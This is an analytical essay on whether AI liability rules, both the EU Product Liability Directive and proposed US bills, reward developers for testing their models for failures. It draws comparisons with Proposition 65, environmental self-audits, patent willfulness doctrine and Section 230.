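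Changing the rules for private lawsuits would remove only part of the risk of having bad findings on file. Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear, but it doesn't stop an agency from demanding a report. Legislators who offer developers protection for their findings would have to decide whether that protection also binds regulators. If it does, regulators lose their best source of information about incidents. If it doesn't, a developer worried about an investigation still has a reason to keep few records of incidents.

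## What similar rules did in other industries

The predictions about burden-shifting so far come mostly from reasoning about what a cost-conscious developer would do, but companies in other industries have faced rules with some of the same features. California's Proposition 65 is the closest, because it makes a business disprove a risk in court. The rules on environmental audits, patents and online platforms did not shift the burden of proof, but they offer evidence on the broader claim that companies avoid learning things that could hurt them legally.

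### California's Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people they expose to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business can skip the warning if the exposure is small enough, but if someone sues, the business has to prove that it was. For a carcinogen, it must show "no significant risk", which regulations define as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed at that level for life. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it must show that a thousand times the exposure would have no observable effect.

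Penalties run up to $2,500 a day. A private citizen can sue even if nobody has been injured, and keeps a quarter of the penalty after winning. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) reports more than 5,000 lawsuits and 22,000 notices threatening to sue.

*Pesticides, Children's Health Policy, and Common Law Tort Claims* (Klass, 2006) describes a 2001 case in which a California appeals court revived a suit over mercury in dental fillings because the dental companies hadn't claimed to have done the risk assessment that would establish a harmless level. Under ordinary rules, the claimant would have had the burden of proof, so the companies' ignorance would have weakened the claimant's case.

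#### Exposure standards and testing

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment publishes "safe harbor" levels, below which no warning is required, so that each business doesn't have to do its own assessment. Klass argues that the burden of proof gave companies a strong reason to supply the data for these levels. By 2005 California had set nearly 300 of them without a legal challenge, which a review panel quoted by Klass called "100 years of progress" by federal standards.

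That is the best evidence that a shifted burden can produce information, but it is limited. According to Polsky and Schwarzman, the total was somewhat above 300 by 2020, for a list of more than 950 chemicals, so most listed chemicals still had no level. Most of the progress apparently came early. The number of levels also doesn't show how much new testing companies paid for, since an agency can base a level on existing studies.

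The law has also made companies look into what their products contain. Polsky and Schwarzman interviewed businesses and found that buyers use the state's list to get ingredient information from reluctant suppliers. They acknowledge that their article is deliberately one-sided, because they set out to describe benefits that other writers had missed and didn't weigh them against the costs.

#### Labels or safer products

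A business that can't prove the exposure it causes is safe, or doesn't want to pay for the proof, can post a warning instead. It needs to know almost nothing to do this, so a warning is an even easier way to avoid liability than the fifty easy questions. Warnings now hang in shops, parking garages and apartment buildings all over California, and both supporters and critics of the law worry that there are too many.

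Whether a company takes this option probably depends on its customers. Few drivers will avoid a garage because of a warning sign, but a food company has good reason to fear a cancer warning on its packaging. OEHHA's *Proposition 65* (2025) credits the law with several changes to products. A 2006 settlement with PepsiCo removed lead from the painted labels of soft drinks imported from Mexico, and a 2008 settlement with Frito-Lay, Heinz and others reduced acrylamide in potato chips and french fries. After the state listed a chemical found in some caramel coloring in 2011, several large soft drink companies changed their recipes.

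These examples come from the agency itself, but Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* describes broader evidence from interviews with companies in more than a dozen sectors. Of theZ people interviewed, 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81% used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said it had also led them to change products they sold outside California. Companies that agree to discuss chemical safety may not be typical, and the researchers had no comparison group. According to Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*, some companies try to predict the next listings and change their products in advance.

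A second study looked for these effects in people's bodies by comparing levels of 37 listed chemicals and related compounds in samples that federal officials collect across the country. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S. following listing under California law* reports that exposures fell after listing and that Californians were generally less exposed than other Americans. Levels of two of the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS fell by 77%, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Real-world impact*. The law doesn't account for all of this. California listed one of the two PFAS, PFOS, in 2017, but 3M, its main American manufacturer, had announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical. Other state rules, such as strict limits on diesel exhaust, probably explain some of the difference between Californians and other Americans.

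The study also found signs that companies had swapped a listed chemical for another toxic one. Bisphenol S, a common replacement for bisphenol A in plastics, has since been added to the list. An AI developer could similarly train a model not to give the one dangerous answer a test measures, but leave it able to give closely related ones.

A rule that makes businesses bear the burden of uncertainty will also make some pay for risks that turn out to be small. *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*, a critical account by the law firm Steptoe, notes that federal courts have faulted California for telling the public, on the basis of animal studies alone, that acrylamide causes cancer in humans. Food companies had already been cutting acrylamide for years before those rulings.

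#### The chemicals nobody has studied

A business bears the burden of proof only for chemicals already on the list. A chemical nobody has studied generally isn't listed, so its manufacturer doesn't have to warn about it or prove anything. A study that found tumors in rats might get it listed. The law therefore gives a company good reason to measure how much of a listed chemical its product releases, and a slight reason not to study an unlisted one. California's OEHHA has itself added 56 carcinogens and 55 reproductive toxicants that no other authority had identified as such at the time.

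Klass's proposal for pesticides would cover unstudied hazards. Before trial, the claimant would have to show that a suitable test existed, or that somebody could reasonably develop one, and that the manufacturer had neither run it nor produced similar data. The court would then presume that skipping the test was careless and that the result would have led a reasonable manufacturer to withdraw or redesign the pesticide. Klass presents California's Proposition 65 as evidence that shifting the burden works, but it is weak evidence for her proposal because a company's burden under that law doesn't depend on whether it looked for new hazards.

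### Environmental self-audits

Since the 1990s, American regulators have also tried to encourage companies to look for their own violations by reducing the penalties for those they find. Under the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy, a company that discovers a violation through its own audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60. It may still have to give up whatever it saved by breaking the rule. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

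#### What companies disclosed

The number is less impressive given the kind of violations companies disclosed. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the economist Alexander Pfaff and the law professor Chris Sanchirico compared the policy's case files with violations that the EPA had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned missing reports than pollution. According to Toffel and Short, Pfaff and Sanchirico's explanation was that disclosing anything significant was a "bad deal" for the company.

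*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached a similar result by comparing all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had been caught violating the rules. Companies used the policy mainly for violations of reporting requirements, and large companies used it more than small ones.

Neither comparison can show what companies found and didn't report. The policy's terms also explain part of the pattern. It excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through legally required monitoring, so a company with a serious problem often had nothing to gain by reporting it.

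#### Who disclosed

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them in a special program. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure.

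The studies may disagree because they use different comparison groups. Companies that have been caught already have the regulator's attention, so comparing against them tends to hide any effect of inspections. That makes Short and Toffel's result more believable, though regulators also choose whom to inspect and may choose facilities that have more to disclose.

The EPA's own campaigns support the same conclusion. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes letters that a regional office sent to 22 small steel mills, offering reduced penalties and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve companies disclosed violations. In another campaign, 45 rock-crushing companies in Missouri came forward and paid an average of about $20,000 each, while one that stayed silent later paid about $400,000. With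 those penalties, a company would save money on average by staying silent only if its chance of getting caught were below 5%. Neither campaign had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many companies would have responded to the offer or the threat alone.

#### Whether their behavior improved

Toffel and Short first found in 2007 that facilities had better compliance records after disclosing. Regulators also inspected those facilities less, and fewer inspections usually find fewer violations, so the records could have improved even if compliance had not.

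In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short used a better measure, the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals that facilities reported. They matched 688 disclosing facilities with others in the same industry with the same recent record of inspections and violations, for a total of 19,986 facilities. After disclosure, releases fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities. Most of that drop came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At those with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Inspections dropped by 17% overall, but again only facilities with clean records benefited.

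This is fairly good evidence that companies that voluntarily disclose violations tend to behave well already, but much weaker evidence that the policy made anyone look harder for them. A new manager who takes pollution seriously might both report an old violation and fix the leaking tanks, and the matching can't rule that out. Facilities also report their own releases. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), again found better compliance and environmental performance among companies that disclosed.

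#### State privileges

More than 20 states went further than the EPA and passed laws that keep audit reports out of court or protect companies from fines for what they disclose. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in the late 1990s to find out whether such laws made a difference. Stoner and Miller report these figures:

| State's approach | Factories auditing four years earlier | Factories auditing when surveyed | Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation |
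|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Milder official policy | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing between the groups of states were not statistically significant. In states with an audit law, 62% of the managers who knew their state's position thought the law had not affected their audits. About 90% of factories that audited said finding violations before an inspector did was a very important reason for auditing. Among factories that didn't audit, 47% in states with audit laws cited fear of how regulators might use the reports, compared with 36% in states with policies, the opposite of what the laws' supporters would expect.

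The survey has several weaknesses. Only 41% of the factories responded. The EPA, which opposed these laws, paid for the survey but didn't design or run it, and Stoner and Miller worked for the agency. All the factories held major environmental permits and most already audited, so there wasn't much room for auditing to increase. Most importantly, the figures show only whether managers said they audited, not whether their audits became more thorough.

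Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed toxic emissions and inspections in each state's industries from 1989 to 2003. They found that audit privileges and limited immunity reduced both, while sweeping immunity increased both. They attribute the increase to companies having less reason to prevent violations they could report without penalty. Stafford (2008) found the same danger in a mathematical model, in which lenient treatment leads to more auditing but can replace deliberate efforts to comply.

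The two results are compatible if privileges led companies to act on audits they were already doing. But Guerrero and Innes didn't observe audits, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. So I would put little weight on the finding that privileges helped, and somewhat more on the warning about complete immunity, which also has a simple explanation.

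A state privilege may also protect less than it appears to. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* explains that in 2021 a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's audit privilege in a Clean Air Act case, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition. A company deciding whether to audit can't rely on such a privilege if it can't predict where it will be sued.

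An earlier theoretical paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), proposed instead that the fine for a violation depend on how hard the company had investigated. A company that looked thoroughly and found a problem would pay less than one with the same problem that hadn't looked. This rule is closer to a failure-to-look trigger than to a privilege, and it keeps the evidence available to everyone else.

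### Patents

Patent law is a useful comparison because knowing about a patent can increase what an infringer owes. A company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it had never heard of the patent, but a court can award up to three times as much if the infringement was willful, which usually requires proof that the company knew of the patent.

As a result, lawyers commonly told engineers not to read other companies' patents, according to Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri's *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003). This advice worked against one purpose of the patent system, which is to publish inventions so that others can learn from them. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission reported that some participants at its hearings avoided reading competitors' patents for fear of triple damages.

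Both accounts rely on what lawyers and companies said, and many of those companies wanted the law changed. Surveys of researchers give a less dramatic picture. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), found that most of the nanotechnology researchers who answered her survey had read patents. This suggests that many researchers never got the advice. It doesn't show that corporate engineers ignored their lawyers, because many of the respondents worked at universities, where the risk of a lawsuit is low.

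In 2007 the federal court that hears patent appeals made willful infringement harder to prove by requiring an objectively high risk of infringement. In 2011 Congress barred patent owners from using a company's failure to get legal advice as proof of willfulness. Then in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected the 2007 test and focused again on what the infringer knew at the time. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that knowing about a patent isn't enough alone.

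These changes could have been a good test of the theory, since engineers should have read more patents after 2007 and fewer after 2016. But in his 2012 study of the first change, Christopher Seaman counted court decisions, and found that judges and juries decided infringement was willful about ten percentage points less often after the change. That result measures the size of the penalty, but doesn't show whether engineers started reading patents.

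### Online platforms

Two early internet cases went further than patent law, because looking for problems made the company liable for the ones it missed. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter on the online service CompuServe allegedly defamed a competitor. CompuServe hadn't reviewed the newsletter before it appeared. A federal court in New York compared the company to a bookstore and dismissed the claim, since CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

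Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It published rules for users, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to lead its discussion boards. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy pointed out that users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court still treated it as a publisher, responsible for the message as a newspaper would be, because it had chosen to control content. The ruling gave other services a reason not to read messages at all.

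Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under one part, a service isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post. Another part protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The second part directly addresses Prodigy's problem, but the first turned out to matter more.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), anonymous messages had falsely linked a man to jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing. He argued that AOL should at least be liable once he had complained. A federal appeals court disagreed and held that AOL was immune even after it knew about the messages. Part of its reasoning was that liability based on notice would discourage services from investigating, because investigating would give them notice more often.

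Immunity stops the law from punishing moderation but gives no one a legal reason to moderate. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this objection in *Doe v. GTE* (2003): precautions cost money, so a company that is immune whether or not it takes them may do nothing. Similarly, a developer with no liability in the worked example would save $1m by skipping a test it had no financial reason to act on.

Large platforms now moderate a great deal, and supporters of Section 230 often credit the law for this, though advertisers and users would probably have demanded much of it anyway. The two court decisions are evidence of the incentives judges created, but not of how many services stopped reading messages, and Congress changed the law within a year of the *Prodigy* decision.

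### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research into children's safety in virtual reality. They said the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed such research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They accused the lawyers of seeking "plausible deniability". Guidance from late 2021 suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that privilege would protect sensitive work, and avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings.

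According to one allegation, a teenager in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual reality. Two of the employees said their boss ordered that the recording and written records of the claim be deleted.

Meta said the allegations relied on a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

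The privacy rules could explain the German deletion, but not the advice about wording. The 180 studies show that Meta kept looking, but lawyers could still have steered researchers away from particular questions, as alleged.

In October 2025, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in a case about harm to teenagers that attorney-client privilege didn't protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about their findings. She found grounds to think the advice was meant to limit the company's liability, and applied an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research findings.

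This is the most direct evidence that fear of legal consequences can affect a technology company's research, but it comes from litigation and from employees in dispute with the company. The cause is also uncertain. The new guidance followed a leak that brought hostile headlines and congressional hearings, and Meta may have feared more of those as much as a jury verdict.

### Which findings carry over to AI developers

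Proposition 65 supports shifting the burden for failures that have already been identified and can be measured. An agency could list dangerous dosage advice, set a rate of dangerous answers that counts as safe, and make the developer prove that its chatbot stays below that rate. Testing this would cost far less than a long-term cancer study costs a chemical company. But as with unstudied chemicals, the developer would have no new reason to look for anything off the list. Somebody else would have to keep adding to it, as OEHHA does, but much faster, because models change more quickly than chemicals.

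A warning label shouldn't count as an alternative to proof. Many chatbots already carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. A cancer warning can lead a shopper to choose another brand, but a notice on every chatbot gives users no reason to switch. If such a notice satisfied the rule, developers would display one and do no further testing.

The audit studies suggest that an AI privilege would achieve less on its own than its supporters hope. Most of the surveyed factories audited without one, largely because an inspector might arrive. AI developers usually have less reason to expect an outsider to find a failure first. Leniency for self-reporting would probably attract mostly minor reports, as it did at the EPA. A regulator can waive its own fine, but the developer would still face lawsuits from anyone the failure injured, and those would cost most in serious cases.

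Patents are a weaker comparison because an engineer can design a good deep fryer without reading one, while an AI developer can't build a useful chatbot without testing it. Advising a developer to avoid knowledge altogether would make no commercial sense, so the advice would have to be more selective, such as to skip one test or keep a worrying result out of an email. Meta, which has many researchers, hundreds of millions of young users and a software product it can change at any time, is accused of almost exactly this. A statute that covers only whether a developer does safety research would miss the problem, so it should also cover who decides which questions the researchers may ask.

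The *Prodigy* problem would return if courts held a developer that monitors some conversations responsible for everything in the others. A drafter can prevent this without copying Section 230's broad immunity, by stating that monitoring doesn't by itself increase a developer's liability for failures the monitoring didn't reveal. The developer would still be responsible for ignoring warnings it received and for failing to do the monitoring a careful developer would have done.

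## How current and proposed AI laws treat looking

In the worked example, a developer had the strongest reason to look for failures when skipping the test would require it to disprove causation. The European Commission proposed a similar rule for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The rules Europe adopted instead, like most of the American bills, depend more on what the model did than on whether its developer looked for the problem.

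### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one, until the EU corrected it in May.) Software counts as a product, and a substantial update to an existing chatbot counts as a new release. The man with the damaged liver would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, unless a presumption helped him, but he wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

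A 2021 ruling by the European Court of Justice is an obstacle to his claim. An Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that this bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. The man would answer that the newspaper only printed someone else's advice, whereas the software generated the advice he received. He probably has the better argument, but the court could take years to confirm it.

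The directive also depends on national laws, which were due by December 9. In a survey updated in August 2026, Covington (2025) found that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs. Germany's parliament first debated its bill in March, and the bill was planned to take effect on December 9, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

#### Disclosure and the presumptions

Once the man has enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". According to the directive's explanatory notes, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying material it already has. A court could therefore make the developer search its logs for other overdoses.

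Refusing to disclose is one of five ways to set off a presumption. The developer may rebut any of them.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | Does the developer gain by looking? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose evidence | Defect | No, a developer with no test results has none to withhold |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Yes, if the requirement covers testing or logging |
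| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Yes, by fixing the fault before it hurts anyone |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| The claimant has established a defect, and this kind of damage typically follows from it | Causation | Slightly, since logs may reveal another cause |

The presumption for obvious malfunctions is a harm trigger. The Council's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a chatbot that quadruples a safe dose is arguably similar. As in the worked example, the presumption would make looking cheaper than not looking if it raised claimants' chances enough. Neither careful testing alone nor a warning would rebut it. The Council's notes say a developer can't avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects", whereas businesses could use blanket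 warnings to avoid liability under California's Proposition 65.

The presumption for difficult cases has attracted the most attention because the Council names machine learning as a source of difficulty. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why that makes her case hard to prove, but she must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely". This standard is a real help to claimants in countries where courts ordinarily demand a high degree of probability. American civil claimants usually need to show only that something is more likely than not, so an American legislature that copied the presumption might change very little. The user who became depressed over a year of conversations could still lose, since without a study she may be unable to show even a likely link.

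Bad findings are somewhat less dangerous to a developer under these rules than in an American court. The directive provides compensation but no punitive damages, and liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so an email proving that a manager knew about the problem adds less to the claim. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but doesn't create a presumption of one. But the test that found dangerous doses in 2% of answers would still help the man prove a defect.

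The Council argues that the presumptions are justified because manufacturers know far more than the people they injure, but it stresses that it wanted to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof. Business groups are uneasy about how courts will apply the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance. At the Forum's March 2026 meeting, executives and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation. Businesses have reason to worry about vagueness, because a developer can't easily tell which records would rebut a presumption that rests on "excessive difficulties".

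#### The defense for undiscoverable defects

Under the development-risk defense, a developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The test is objective. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the particular manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did.

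This means a developer gains little by staying ignorant of its product's faults. A developer that never asked its chatbot about painkillers, or asked only fifty easy questions, can't use the defense, because anyone could have found the error by asking. If the company still controls the product after release, for example by hosting and updating a chatbot, knowledge that becomes available during that period also counts. The developer then has to follow new testing methods as other people publish them. It also can't argue that a fault arose after release if the fault came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

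Developers can still benefit from collective ignorance, because the research of a few frontier developers largely determines what anyone could discover. Suppose one of them could invent a test for a failure that appears only after months of conversation. Its safest course legally would be not to invent the test. Publishing the test would prevent every developer, including the inventor, from using the defense that the defect was undiscoverable. Keeping it secret might preserve that defense for competitors, but the inventor would struggle to argue that a defect it had found was undiscoverable.

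Countries may remove the defense by keeping existing laws that do so, or by introducing new ones for specific categories of product if they are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country that did this for frontier AI would make developers liable for harm from unknown dangers, which only they are likely to discover.

#### The proposal Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in 2022 and since withdrawn, dealt with negligence rather than defects. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output. If the duty was to run a dosage test, the man wouldn't have had to reconstruct what the missing test would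 have shown. The court would also have presumed a breach if the defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system.

Under the proposal, only certain breaches of the EU's AI Act could trigger the presumption against companies that supply high-risk systems. These included poor training data and failure to correct a known problem, but not failure to monitor a system after release. For other systems, including most general-purpose chatbots, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

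The proposed AI Liability Directive would have rewarded looking for failures more directly than the Product Liability Directive does, because a developer that had met its duties wouldn't have faced the presumption of causation. Industry critics considered it unnecessary given the other new rules. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and dropped the proposal, over the objections of Axel Voss, who was handling it in the European Parliament. Negligence claims now depend on each country's ordinary law.

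#### Whether a breach of the AI Act shifts the burden

The AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build in logging, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product can be presumed defective if the product itself, rather than the company, fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement. The Council's notes expressly include a product that lacks the required logging function, but they don't mention a company that installs the function and never reads the logs. A court could decide that such a product complies even though the company doesn't, so breaching a monitoring duty is much less certain to create the presumption than leaving out the logging.

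The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a claimant can't base a presumption on breach of these duties. The other four triggers still apply, and medical devices remain subject to their existing rules. Many people harmed by the listed uses couldn't rely on the directive anyway, since it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan.

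The delay may matter more for systems released before the deadline. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep the exemption by releasing a system early and leaving its design largely unchanged, even if the system has faults that need fixing.

The postponement changes almost nothing for the painkiller chatbot, because a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. Its developer may instead have duties that the AI Act has imposed since August 2025 on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing and tracking serious incidents. These duties address large-scale risks and apply to the company rather than the product, so breaching them probably wouldn't create a presumption of defect in a case about one overdose. They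 matter more in practice because they make the developer produce records, which the man can ask a court to order it to disclose.

### Product liability bills in the United States

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Neither has legal force unless a state enacts it. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat advanced models as products. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for disasters.

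US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page shows the bill still in committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

| Bill | What helps the claimant | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The court may assume missing records would have hurt the developer | Produce records of its testing and monitoring |
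| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The developer must prove its claim that somebody else's changes to the model caused the harm | Show what changed, and that the change caused the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | The jury may infer a defect from the kind of incident | Show another cause |
| AI LEAD Act | A product that breaches a safety law counts as defective | Show that it complied, or dispute causation |
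| ARCH Act | The claimant needn't prove carelessness or a defect | Dispute causation |

#### The Institute's record duty

Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider how the developer tested and monitored it. Under the Act's factors, testers need enough independence, time and access to find foreseeable failures, and the developer has to test again after substantially improving the model. It must also have channels for receiving reports of harm and a process for investigating them. A developer that tested its model with only fifty easy questions, or ignored a hospital's letter reporting harm, wouldn't satisfy these factors.

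The developer must keep records "sufficient to establish" all this for at least six years after release. A developer that never ran a dosage test can't produce records of one, so a court could draw an adverse inference even though nobody destroyed anything. The European disclosure rule doesn't cover that case. The records must also include any decision to release a model despite a known risk, so a developer couldn't lawfully protect itself by leaving such decisions unrecorded.

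The inference is optional and covers only the factors in the bill, such as whether the testing was adequate. The man's transcript may prove the rest of his case, but the user with depression would still need evidence that the chatbot can cause depression, so her developer could still gain by never studying whether it does.

The bill fully reverses the burden of persuasion on only one issue. A developer that blames somebody else's modification must prove that the modification was substantial and that it caused the harm. That takes good evidence of how the original model behaved, which gives the developer a reason to test before release. The exception doesn't cover changes that the developer "knew or should have known" the release would make possible, so it wouldn't help the developer to avoid checking how easily users could remove the safeguards.

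The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that only developers can see and control the choices that make a model safe, and that liability would reward safe products without additional regulation. It also says startups and university researchers would be exempt, but the bill's definitions don't ensure that. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has used a very large amount of computing power for training *or* who controls a frontier model, and its definition of a frontier model contains no computing threshold. A startup with a modest general-purpose chatbot that could cause a death might therefore count as a frontier developer. The ARCH Act uses "and" there, so the "or" may be a drafting mistake, but a legislature should fix it before copying the text.

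A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum opposes open-ended liability and holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The Institute's bill instead makes safeguards against foreseeable misuse part of the test for a defect. On whether developers will look for failures, the Institute has the better argument, because a developer with no responsibility for misuse has less reason to find out how criminals could use its model.

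The ARCH Act would apply to disasters such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1bn in property damage within a year. It includes no factors about testing and doesn't require developers to keep records. A developer would gain from looking for failures only if doing so prevented a disaster. Because the bill doesn't require insurance, that incentive would be weak for a developer that couldn't pay the damages.

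#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. It defines design to include testing and auditing, so people could sue a developer for carelessly failing to test. Its definition of harm is far wider than Europe's and includes financial loss, which would help victims of a phishing campaign.

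Under the bill, the claimant keeps the burden of proof. If defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident, and the defect wasn't plainly irrelevant, the jury may infer that a defect caused the harm. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine but can also help the claimant prove causation. The bill applies the inference to claims of careless design, where a developer's testing record is also relevant. That record is no defense to the bill's strict liability claim, which claimants would presumably choose when they could.

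For warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, given the science of the time. Ignorance of a risk that a simple test would reveal is therefore a poor defense. A product that breaches a safety law is treated as defective, and the developer cannot rebut this, at least for the risks that law addresses. As in Europe, though, the product itself must be in breach, so it is arguable whether the rule covers a company that merely failed to monitor.

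Durbin argues that opening the courts to victims will force companies to design for safety, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition compares AI with car brakes and aspirin, which product liability has long covered.

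Lawyers have raised two main objections to the bill. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths, although no court had yet held a developer liable for one. The National Law Review questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that happened before enactment. Retroactive liability also discourages developers from looking for failures. A developer can no longer do pre-release testing on a model it released in 2024, but it can decide not to investigate what that model did.

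### Bills built on recklessness or a duty of care

Hawley has since turned to AI agents that hack other systems. He announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the bill, which covers civil and criminal liability, around October 1, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

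Recklessness is a poor standard for encouraging developers to look for failures. A developer that tests its agents and finds they sometimes attack other computers is easier to call reckless than one that never checked. The standard could therefore excuse the developers who understood their product least, even though Hawley argues for the bill on the grounds that people who make a dangerous product should answer for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Strict liability would remove the advantage of appearing unaware, though claimants would still have to prove causation.

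Other proposals would judge developers by what they should have done. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Harm can be foreseeable even if the company failed to foresee it. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a discussion draft in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Whether it would reward developers for looking for failures depends on what those third parties would have to prove.

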